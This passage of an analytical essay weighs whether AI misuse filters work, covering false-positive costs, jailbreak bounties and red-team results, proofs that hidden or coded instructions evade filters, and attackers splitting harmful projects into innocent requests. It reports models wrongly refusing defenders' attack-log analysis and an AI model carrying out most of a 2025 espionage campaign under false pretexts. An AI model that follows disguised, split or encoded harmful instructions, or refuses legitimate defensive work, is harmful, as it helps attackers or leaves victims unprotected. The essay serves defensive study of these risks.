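The first account did not name the models that refused. According to Forlini, a longer report that Hugging Face published later that month identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. Anthropic classes the study of attack logs as a benign use that Fable should allow, so the refusals were probably errors by Anthropic's own standard. The classifiers check everything the model reads, and an attack log consists largely of attacks, which would explain the refusals.

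Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack, but observed that no usage policy had restrained the attacker, while the safeguards on hosted models had hampered the defence. The case is good evidence that filters can hamper defenders. But the attacking agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, where filters on public accounts could not have stopped them, so the case is poor evidence about how well filters stop attackers.

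Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, drew a stronger lesson from it. It calls the harm to defenders a "safety penalty" and advises security teams to arrange access to a model whose restrictions they control themselves. For example, a team could automatically send any refused request to a smaller model on its own machines, or an industry could share an unrestricted one. Cisco sells security services, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. Talos also claims in its essay that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face did not mention a delay in its July 16 account. Talos makes a better point when it says that other victims, such as a hospital or a town council, could not have replaced their model as quickly as Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open-weight models.

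Hugging Face was more restrained, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. Verified access could also help, but even for its Defense Access tier, Anthropic's target for a decision is two days. By Forlini's timeline the attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, so a victim that applied only after noticing an intruder could lose much of the time it had to respond. Defenders therefore need to arrange verification before an emergency too.

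### When one missed request matters more

Providers know they block many harmless requests, but they argue that one missed request could be catastrophic. Anthropic gave this reason for blocking almost all of biology at first. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user help not available anywhere else.

How convincing the reply is depends on how much harm the filter prevents. In the earlier example, the filter stopped 95 harmful exchanges and blocked 5,000 harmless ones. If each false positive wastes $20 of someone's time, the total cost is $100,000. The filter is then worth having if each of the 95 blocks prevents, on average, more than about $1,050 of expected harm. The table compares some invented cases. Its probabilities include only harm that would not have happened without the model's help.

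| Type of misuse | Chance that an answered request causes the harm | Size of the harm | Expected harm that 95 blocks prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 in 20 | $1,000 | $4,750 |
| Engineered outbreak, low estimate | 1 in 100 million | $1 trillion | $950,000 |
| Engineered outbreak, high estimate | 1 in 1 million | $1 trillion | $95 million |

The case for blocking is weak for phishing. Each successful email does limited damage, the attacker could have written it without help, and mail scanners may still catch it. The same is true of most disinformation. Anthropic seems to agree, since none of the special classifiers around Fable covers persuasive writing in general.

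The case for blocking is strongest for biological weapons. Even a tiny chance of an outbreak can outweigh thousands of false positives, and an outbreak cannot be patched like a software flaw. DNA-synthesis screening is valuable, but it guards only one step in making a weapon. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. This supports filters less than it seems to, because Anthropic thinks well-resourced attackers such as states could get past its safeguards.

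But the possibility of a catastrophe justifies blocking only so many harmless exchanges. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.05% to 5%, the filter would block about 500,000 of them, at a cost of $20 each, or $10 million in total. The filter would still be worthwhile on the high estimate of the danger but not on the low one, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. A blocked exchange may also cost a biologist far more than $20. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, so a filter that delays a treatment could lead to deaths.

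Cyberattacks fall between these cases. An attack on a power grid or a hospital could kill people, and a model that can take over a network for less than $200 makes attempts cheap. But victims can repair the damage from most attacks, and defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A block can make an attack worse if it stops the victim from investigating. A filter on biology is less likely to make an attack worse in this way.

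The reply also applies more strongly to some cyber tasks than to others. Defenders and attackers both need to find a flaw first, but most defenders can repair it without writing a working attack. Anthropic drew roughly this line with Fable 5.1, when it let all users search source code for flaws but continued to block exploit writing. Professional testers who need working exploits still have to apply for verified access, and incident responders may be blocked if the filter fails to recognise an attack log.

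## Whether filters hold against determined users

Most people blocked by a filter give up or reword an honest question, but a determined attacker keeps trying and learns from each block. Providers therefore pay outsiders to attack their filters, and government institutes and specialist firms run their own tests. A result such as "no jailbreak found" means little unless the reader knows who tried, for how long, and what output counted as success.

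### The 2025 trial and the public challenge

Anthropic let outsiders attack a prototype of its first Constitutional Classifiers for two months. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten. By the company's estimate, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. Some may still have gotten dangerous answers, because a jailbreak counted only if it worked on all ten questions.

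The prototype also blocked too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Its more practical successor stopped about 95% of attacks in automated tests with 10,000 artificial prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known and some aimed at classifiers. The list of prompts was fixed, so the tests didn't measure how well the system holds up against a person who changes approach after a refusal.

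In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, with a method that needed substantial changes for some questions. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

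Two features of the contest helped the attackers. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a real weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In normal service, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on what it learned. But the contest lasted only a week and the top prize was $20,000, while a state or a criminal group could spend far more time and money.

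### What an unsuccessful search proves

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the earlier trial and one in the public challenge, but the two filters may have been equally strong. In the challenge, testers found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If discoveries come at random at that average rate, the chance of finding none in N hours is e^(−N/3,700), which is about 44% for the trial's 3,000 hours.

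An unsuccessful search does set a limit, though. If testers find λ jailbreaks per hour on average, the chance that they find none in N hours is:

P(none) = e^(−λN)

If testers find jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in N hours falls below 5% once λN is greater than about 3. After N hours without a jailbreak, they can therefore be fairly confident that λ is no higher than 3/N. For 3,000 hours, that upper limit is one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. For 1,000 hours, it is one per 330 hours, or about two months of full-time work for one person. Few casual users would spend that long, but a well-funded group could.

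Even this limit applies only to people like those who tried, working on the same version of the system. The formula counts every hour equally, but a thousand people who each spend an hour will mostly repeat the same obvious attempts, while one person who spends a thousand hours can build on each failure. The limit also does not cover methods that nobody had thought of at the time.

### Counting weaknesses in the 2026 version

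For the next generation of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues also counted partial successes. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got such answers to at least six of the questions, and a universal jailbreak if it got them to all eight.

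They tested four designs in this way. The last column shows the share of real traffic that each design refused.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

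Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took an average of 27 hours each, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

These counts are too small to rank the designs with much confidence. If the final design were only as strong as the exchange classifier, testers making 198,000 attempts would find 1.75 vulnerabilities on average, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. If it were only as strong as the previous generation, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The testers also faced different questions and payment terms for the last two designs. The final design is much cheaper to run and probably more robust, but the evidence for the saving is stronger.

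The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's summary of the work reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original classifiers to 0.05%. The drop is about 32% when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues recorded for the previous generation. The cascade refused slightly less traffic than the final design.

The cascade is the clearest example of how a bounty measures only what its own participants can do. Its testers made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

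The half-detail rule would also have excluded a jailbreak that got 40% of the detail on every question, though a trained chemist might be able to fill in the rest. The rule therefore tests protection against novices better than protection against a skilled team.

### Fable 5 before its launch

Tests of cyber filters have to cover longer work, because an attacker may want the model to carry out an intrusion over many steps. Anthropic had several groups attack Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the launch in June 2026. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* collects the results from the system card:

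| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one simple, dual-use task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours of trying to create ransomware | No success |
| Unnamed partner | Single requests, using 30 publicly known techniques | No harmful answers |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | A working attack on a flaw in Firefox |
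| AISI | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions, then for some multi-step actions, but no complete attack |

Two of these groups, 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs, tested Fable's safeguards on the weaker Opus 4.8 rather than attacking the finished product. The version of the safeguards that Trajectory Labs tested was also an earlier one.

AISI found its first jailbreak within a few hours, and the jailbreak worked on questions about both finding and exploiting flaws. That seems broader than anything the public bounty produced in 1,000 hours. AISI warned against using its times to compare Fable with other models, because the testing window was short and AISI had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Its result still shows that a few skilled people can get further than a much larger public effort.

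Anthropic also built an automated attacker, which had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could go back and try again whenever the filter blocked it. It succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says most of these tasks were simple and it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones.

Anthropic concluded in the system card that breaking Fable's safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". On ExploitBench, a capability test in which nobody was trying to evade the filter, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. This delay suggests that a model working as an agent may complete part of a harmful task before the filter has enough evidence to stop it.

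### Disagreement after the launch

SecurityWeek reported that shortly after Fable 5's public release, someone known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, concluded that users had bypassed the restriction within days. At the end of June, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and that the reported jailbreaks were minor.

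Both descriptions can be true, because a critic needs only one example to show that someone has got past the filter, while Anthropic was asking whether anyone could get past it for a whole class of dangerous tasks. Etay Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, told SC Media that such protections were more like speed bumps than barricades, able to slow attackers down but unlikely to stop those with the time and resources to keep trying. This is close to Anthropic's own aim of making jailbreaks take a lot of time and resources, though Maor was less optimistic about the outcome.

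### A failure hidden behind a working filter

If an attacker gets past the classifiers, the model's refusal training may still stop the request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how working classifiers can hide a failure in refusal training. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received several variants of the model from OpenAI on October 26. Some had full production safeguards. One had its biology classifiers switched off, and another had neither classifiers nor refusal training for biology.

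In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The early variant without classifiers refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30. A week later, OpenAI supplied a corrected variant that refused every request. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

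The variants with production safeguards refused every request both before and after the correction, so a tester with access only to those variants would have seen no change. But anyone who got past the early variant's classifiers, or a trusted user for whom OpenAI had turned them off, would have met almost no further resistance. The model behind the safeguards had considerable skill, since the variant without any safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test.

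SecureBio's refusal rates come from a fixed set of tasks, so they show whether the safeguards were switched on and covered the subject, but not how long they would last against someone trying to get around them. A filter should, at a minimum, refuse every direct request.

### What a success rate measures

Other published figures make chatbots look much easier to defeat. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The headline gave success rates of up to 88%. "Information about biological weapons" can mean anything from encyclopedia facts to laboratory instructions, so the number of turns alone is a poor measure of the danger.

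The 88% matches the highest figure in a report that Cisco had published in May, where it belonged to a different model and covered many kinds of harmful request. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models from five companies, first with single prompts and then in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Some of their success rates were:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
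|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

These rates are the share of attacks that Cisco's own evaluation process labelled as meeting the attacker's objective. The objective might be profanity, hate speech or specialised advice, and Cisco chose prompts for their difficulty. For most kinds of harm, each model faced only about five conversational attacks. Conley and Chang call the rates properties of their test, not estimates of real-world harm. They also say they tested the models themselves, not finished products with content filters, so their figures are better evidence about refusal training than about server-side filters.

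Cisco has a commercial interest in such results. It sells AI Defense, a product that companies use to test and protect their AI systems, so it gains if customers believe that models need outside testing. Amy Chang, one of the report's two authors, also co-wrote the announcement that Cisco would add Anthropic's most powerful model to that product (Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*).

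Its comparison of the two kinds of test is still useful. GPT-5.4 looked nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but in conversation attackers succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Opus. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did much better in conversation than on single prompts. A test of single prompts can therefore rank models in the wrong order. The unnamed partner that got no harmful answers from Fable 5 used only single requests, so its result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

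The same July article also reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, which suggests that safeguards can be too strict for some users while being too loose for others.

### Time to a bypass

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the time its experts needed to find them varied widely. For biological misuse, it rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

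Seven hours is a large improvement, but it is also a single working day. By contrast, Anthropic reported thousands of hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. The systems and criteria differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Such times also mean little unless testers report who was working and what tools they had.

Davies also concludes from AISI's tests that protection is uneven. Experts needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. More capable models are also not automatically harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the gains in resistance to the engineering effort that developers put into their safeguards.

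It is also easier to base a decision on how long a jailbreak takes than on a pass mark. Suppose a jailbreak takes an expert 7 hours, at a made-up rate of $200 an hour. The cost of about $1,400 would deter someone who wants to send a few phishing emails, but not someone who hopes to extort millions from a hospital. A jailbreak that takes 1,000 hours would cost $200,000, and the attacker would also have to avoid a ban throughout. Automated tools could lower these costs considerably.

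### Breadth and repair

Two bypasses that took equally long to find can differ greatly in what they allow. Cunningham and colleagues measured part of this difference by counting how many of the eight questions an attack could get the model to answer. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks also covers breadth, as well as how much the attacker gains and how easy the method is to find and use.

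The number of tasks a jailbreak unlocks matters most for a long process such as making a weapon. In cybersecurity, a narrow jailbreak can do more damage, because one working attack on a widely used program may be enough to enter thousands of networks. Counting unlocked tasks would understate the danger in that case.

A bypass also matters less if the provider closes it quickly. Let T be the time an attacker needs to find a bypass and R the time it works before the provider blocks it. If the attacker starts looking again after each repair, the share of time during which they have a working bypass is:

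share = R / (T + R)

The table applies this to some invented values.

| Time to find a bypass | Repaired after 60 days | After 7 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| 30 days | 67% | 19% | 3% |
| 100 days | 38% | 7% | 1% |

A filter that is broken after 30 days but repaired within a day gives attackers less time with a working bypass than one that is broken after 100 days and repaired after a week. Most bounties and contests measure only how long a filter takes to break. The public challenge of 2025 also ruled out repairs, so it probably made the whole defence look weaker than it would be in normal use.

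There is less evidence about R. OpenAI took a week to correct the refusal failure that SecureBio reported, though that was before release. Anthropic had to fix Fable 5's safeguards after launch, when Amazon researchers found a way past them. The US government learned of the bypass and imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Nobody could use the bypass in the meantime because the model was suspended. If it had stayed in service, 18 days would have been a long time to leave the bypass open, given that an AI system can take over a simulated company network in hours.

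The repair also made the filter more likely to flag harmless coding and debugging. If a provider widens the filter after every new jailbreak, legitimate users will have more harmless requests flagged each time. Blocking one technique 99% of the time also doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, but its post gives no figures or details of the tests, so CAISI's verdict is hard to compare with AISI's times.

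A provider can't start fixing a bypass until it knows about it. Anthropic has opened a permanent programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Both shorten R for jailbreaks found by people who want to report them. An attacker who means to use a jailbreak will keep it secret, so it will work until the provider notices the misuse itself.

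## Whether harmful work can be told from legitimate work

Even a filter that nobody could trick would have to classify requests as harmful or legitimate from their text alone. The same text can serve a good or a bad purpose, and a harmful project can consist of many steps that each look innocent.

### The same work in different hands

The developers of live vaccines and captopril had good reasons to handle dangerous material, but someone planning to hurt people might take the same steps. They differ in what they do afterwards, which they don't have to reveal in a request. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers exploit this by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

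A simple formula shows how much a filter can learn from a text:

odds of harm after reading = odds of harm before reading × L

The odds are the number of malicious senders for each honest one. L is the rate at which malicious users send a given text divided by the rate at which honest users send it. If both send it equally often, L is 1 and reading the text doesn't change the odds. A better classifier can't help then, because the text contains no evidence about whether its sender is malicious.

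Finding security flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and even a patch can help attackers, who may work out from it what was wrong with the old version. Anthropic still wants to allow much of this work because knowing what to fix helps defenders more than it helps attackers. But it prohibits some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software, because attackers gain far more from them. Its categories therefore depend partly on who benefits most overall, so some individual requests will be wrongly allowed or prohibited. For practice attacks, Anthropic says that legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with what authorisation.

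The line between harmful and legitimate work also changes over time. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw discovered in 2021 in very common software. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

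Experts can disagree about whether the same piece of work is harmful or legitimate. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon's concerns about Fable 5 centred on "proofs of concept", which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws.

### Judging what an answer means

Some computer scientists have tried to prove that filters must fail. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues examined filters that judge a text's meaning rather than check for particular words.

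The first argument concerns computer programs, which many models can write. It uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. The theorem shows that if some programs behave in a certain way, such as stealing passwords, and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way. A perfect filter for harmful programs is therefore impossible.

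Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They argue that the practical problem is still hard, and point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses. But antivirus software stops many malicious programs without being able to judge every possible one, which is a reason not to read too much into the theorem.

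Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can follow an instruction to write its answer in a code.
- The user may know how to decode the answer, and the filter doesn't know which code the user has.
- A harmful answer is still harmful in code if the reader can decode it.

Suppose a model can produce only four texts, A, B, C and D, and the provider forbids A and B. A user might have a code in which C stands for A. A filter that sees only C can't rule this out, and the same is true of D. To be certain of blocking every harmful answer, it would have to block all four texts. In general, if P is the set of permitted texts and Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n, the only consistent choices are:

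P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

Real filters work with probabilities. A poem might be a coded recipe, but most users who ask for a poem have no secret code, so a provider can let it through and accept a small risk. The provider would have to permit everything or nothing only if it had to treat every text that might be a coded recipe as though it were one.

The proof also applies only to filters that check the answer alone. A filter that also reads the request may detect the instruction to use a code. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't cover such filters, and they did not examine methods that read a model's internal activations. One of Anthropic's newer classifiers reads the answer together with the request, and another uses the model's activations. The proof doesn't show that these classifiers must fail, though they still could.

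A provider could get more certainty by approving in advance every text the model may return. The model would then work like a large lookup table, and checking every combination of requests and answers could be unreasonably expensive.

### Filters weaker than the model

A second line of research starts from the computing power that filtering requires. A provider has to check every request, so it wants a filter that is much smaller and faster than the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that this worries cryptographers because the model, with its greater computing power, can work out things that the filter can't.

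Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that others can solve only after a set amount of computation. In one well-known design, the solver has to calculate:

f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

The solver starts with the number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. With n = 77 and r = 2, the first four results are 4, 16, 25 and 9. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use this to skip almost all the work. Even if t is a million, the maker needs only four squarings to get the answer, which is again 9. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody else can find the two factors in a reasonable time. As far as cryptographers know, the solver can't save time by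 using more computers, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model with a matching set of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The harmful instruction is concealed in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but the provider could use such a filter in place of the model, and would have to make sure that it was safe too.

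They also proved a result about filters that check a model's answers. It covers cases where the filter can be more powerful than the model, but recognising the harm takes far more computation than either can do. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They point out that a filter is easy to build when the harm in an answer is easy to recognise. The result therefore matters more for subtle, long-term effects than for something like an explicit recipe for a nerve agent.

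The theorem about prompts shows only that at least one such model exists. The model that Ball and colleagues construct searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, solves any it finds and obeys the contents. They concede in the 2025 paper that this behaviour may be contrived. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue that one such model is enough, because an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing a model's internals needs the filter to work for every model.

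That is a good argument against a regulator certifying one filter for models it can't inspect. It has less force against a provider, which only has to protect its own model and can study and retrain it. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that use the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't separate a system's intelligence from its judgement, which favours refusal training and activation probes over a filter outside the model. Quanta Magazine's conclusion that there will always be a way around any protection a developer builds goes further than the proof.

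### Why the proofs give no failure rate

Both papers concern the worst case. They show that some harmful text can get past a certain kind of filter, but not how often anyone will send it. A provider needs to know the second figure:

share of harmful requests missed = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₂

Here s is the share of harmful requests that use a method the filter handles badly, m₁ is the chance that the filter misses one of those requests, and m₂ is the chance that it misses any other harmful request. Suppose m₁ is 100% and m₂ is 1%. If one harmful request in 10,000 uses such a method, the filter misses about 1% of all harmful requests. If half of them do, it misses 50.5%. The theorem holds in both cases, so only testing and monitoring can show which is closer to reality.

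The proofs rule out a guarantee that a small, separate filter will catch every harmful request to every model. Ball and colleagues also warn against dismissing a weakness because it looks artificial. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum by using a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Once someone turns an obscure weakness into a convenient tool, attacks can rise quickly.

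### Harm divided among innocent requests

An attacker may be able to get help with a harmful task without hiding anything, by asking only for parts that are harmless on their own. Glukhov and colleagues point to a loophole that the novelist Isaac Asimov found in his own Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Several robots each carry out a task that seems harmless to them, and together they poison someone. A filter that checks one request at a time has the same weakness. It may classify every request correctly and still let the attacker get help with the crime, because the harm lies in how the person combines the answers.

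Many parts of a harmful project are also parts of ordinary work. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* gives the example of people who used a model to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

Looking at related requests together can reveal more. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and that each of ten requests is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds of harm triple with each one:

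| Related requests considered together | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 4 | 0.08% |
| 7 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 37% |

With the earlier hypothetical penalties of 1,000 for answering a harmful request and 10 for refusing a harmless one, blocking becomes worthwhile when the probability of harm reaches about 1%. A filter that scores each request separately would allow all ten, while one that also takes the earlier requests into account would start blocking at the seventh.

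But the requests are not really independent. An honest security tester may make all ten, because a practice attack involves the same steps as a real one. From the whole series, a provider can tell that someone is breaking into a network, but not whether the network's owner agreed to it.

A user who divides a project must also know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together. Glukhov and colleagues note that a model which supplied only the letters of the alphabet would teach nothing to someone who could already arrange them into the forbidden text. An expert who wants to save time can therefore gain more from innocent pieces than a novice who needs the overall plan, though Glukhov and colleagues warn that a model might supply the plan too.

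### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign in which the attackers had divided their work in this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

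The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that broke each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. They also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and to be testing their clients' defences. These tactics hid the purpose of each task and the lack of permission for it, either of which could have given the attackers away.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.

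The sustained activity eventually led to detection. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The case is evidence that a provider can notice a pattern after missing the individual steps, but by then some of the intrusions had succeeded.

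Other experts questioned how independently the model had worked. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the surrounding system, which was the hardest part. A person also had to review Claude's results before it moved from finding targets to testing them for weaknesses. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. The 80% to 90% figure is therefore a share of the work done during the attacks and leaves out much of the preparation.

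The report was also hard to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can search for in their own networks. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but said that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was quoted in The Stack accusing Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta published such models, so it also had an interest in the argument.

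Most of this criticism concerns how much of the work the model did, which matters less here than how the attackers got its help. Some of the sceptics found that part of the account believable. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science that parts of the story were probably overstated, but that the description of attackers splitting the work into small tasks was credible (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*).

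Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could use a private one, and suggested that the group wanted people to notice. If so, the fact that Anthropic caught it is weak evidence that Anthropic would catch one that was trying to stay hidden.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons split its software work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods for defence customers despite European trade controls. The buyer's supplier searches and requests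 for quotes seemed "individually mundane".

Anthropic found none of this misuse on Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation. This may mean that the models' stricter safeguards work. But Fable 5 went on sale only in June 2026, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### More context, broader blocks and higher costs

One remedy is to give the classifier more context. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups each new request with earlier ones on related subjects. It sends suspicious groups to a second monitor, which assesses whether the requests belong to a coordinated attack. Few requests go beyond the quick first check, so the system adds little delay. In tests it caught cyberattacks after fewer harmful requests than a standard monitor did, but the researchers conclude that it "does not solve" the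 problem. It works best if the provider can link activity across accounts, and it can't establish whether a user has permission to test a network.

Blocking a whole subject, as Anthropic first did with biology, avoids having to judge intent, but honest users lose the same help. The classifier only has to detect that a request is about biology, which is much easier than detecting a biological weapons project. This also protects against a harmful project split into several requests, as long as most of them belong to the blocked subject. Subject blocking would not have stopped the Russian buyer, whose requests were mostly ordinary business correspondence.

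The most modest aim is to make misuse harder. An attacker who divides a project has to plan the pieces, check the answers and put them together. In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to verify its results. If each answer has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, only about 36% of projects with 20 pieces will have no serious errors.

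Some of these obstacles are shrinking. If better models reduce the error rate to 1%, about 82% of the same projects will be free of serious errors. According to Anthropic, by September 2026 every class of attacker it had investigated was using the espionage group's approach, and anyone could download free software that reproduced much of the system the group had worked so hard to build.

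## Whether a provider can identify its users and watch them over time

A provider can notice a harmful project spread over many requests only if it knows which requests belong together. This requires accounts that correspond to real people and records that go back far enough. Bans also require both, because an attacker who returns under a new name starts with a clean history.

### Real accounts in the wrong hands

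Even if a provider verifies a customer correctly, someone else can use the account by stealing the customer's API key, the code that lets a program log in. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes criminals it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one under the company's name for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

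A stolen key does more damage if it belongs to someone with trusted access, because that access has looser safeguards. The access programmes therefore set rules for logins as well as for applicants.

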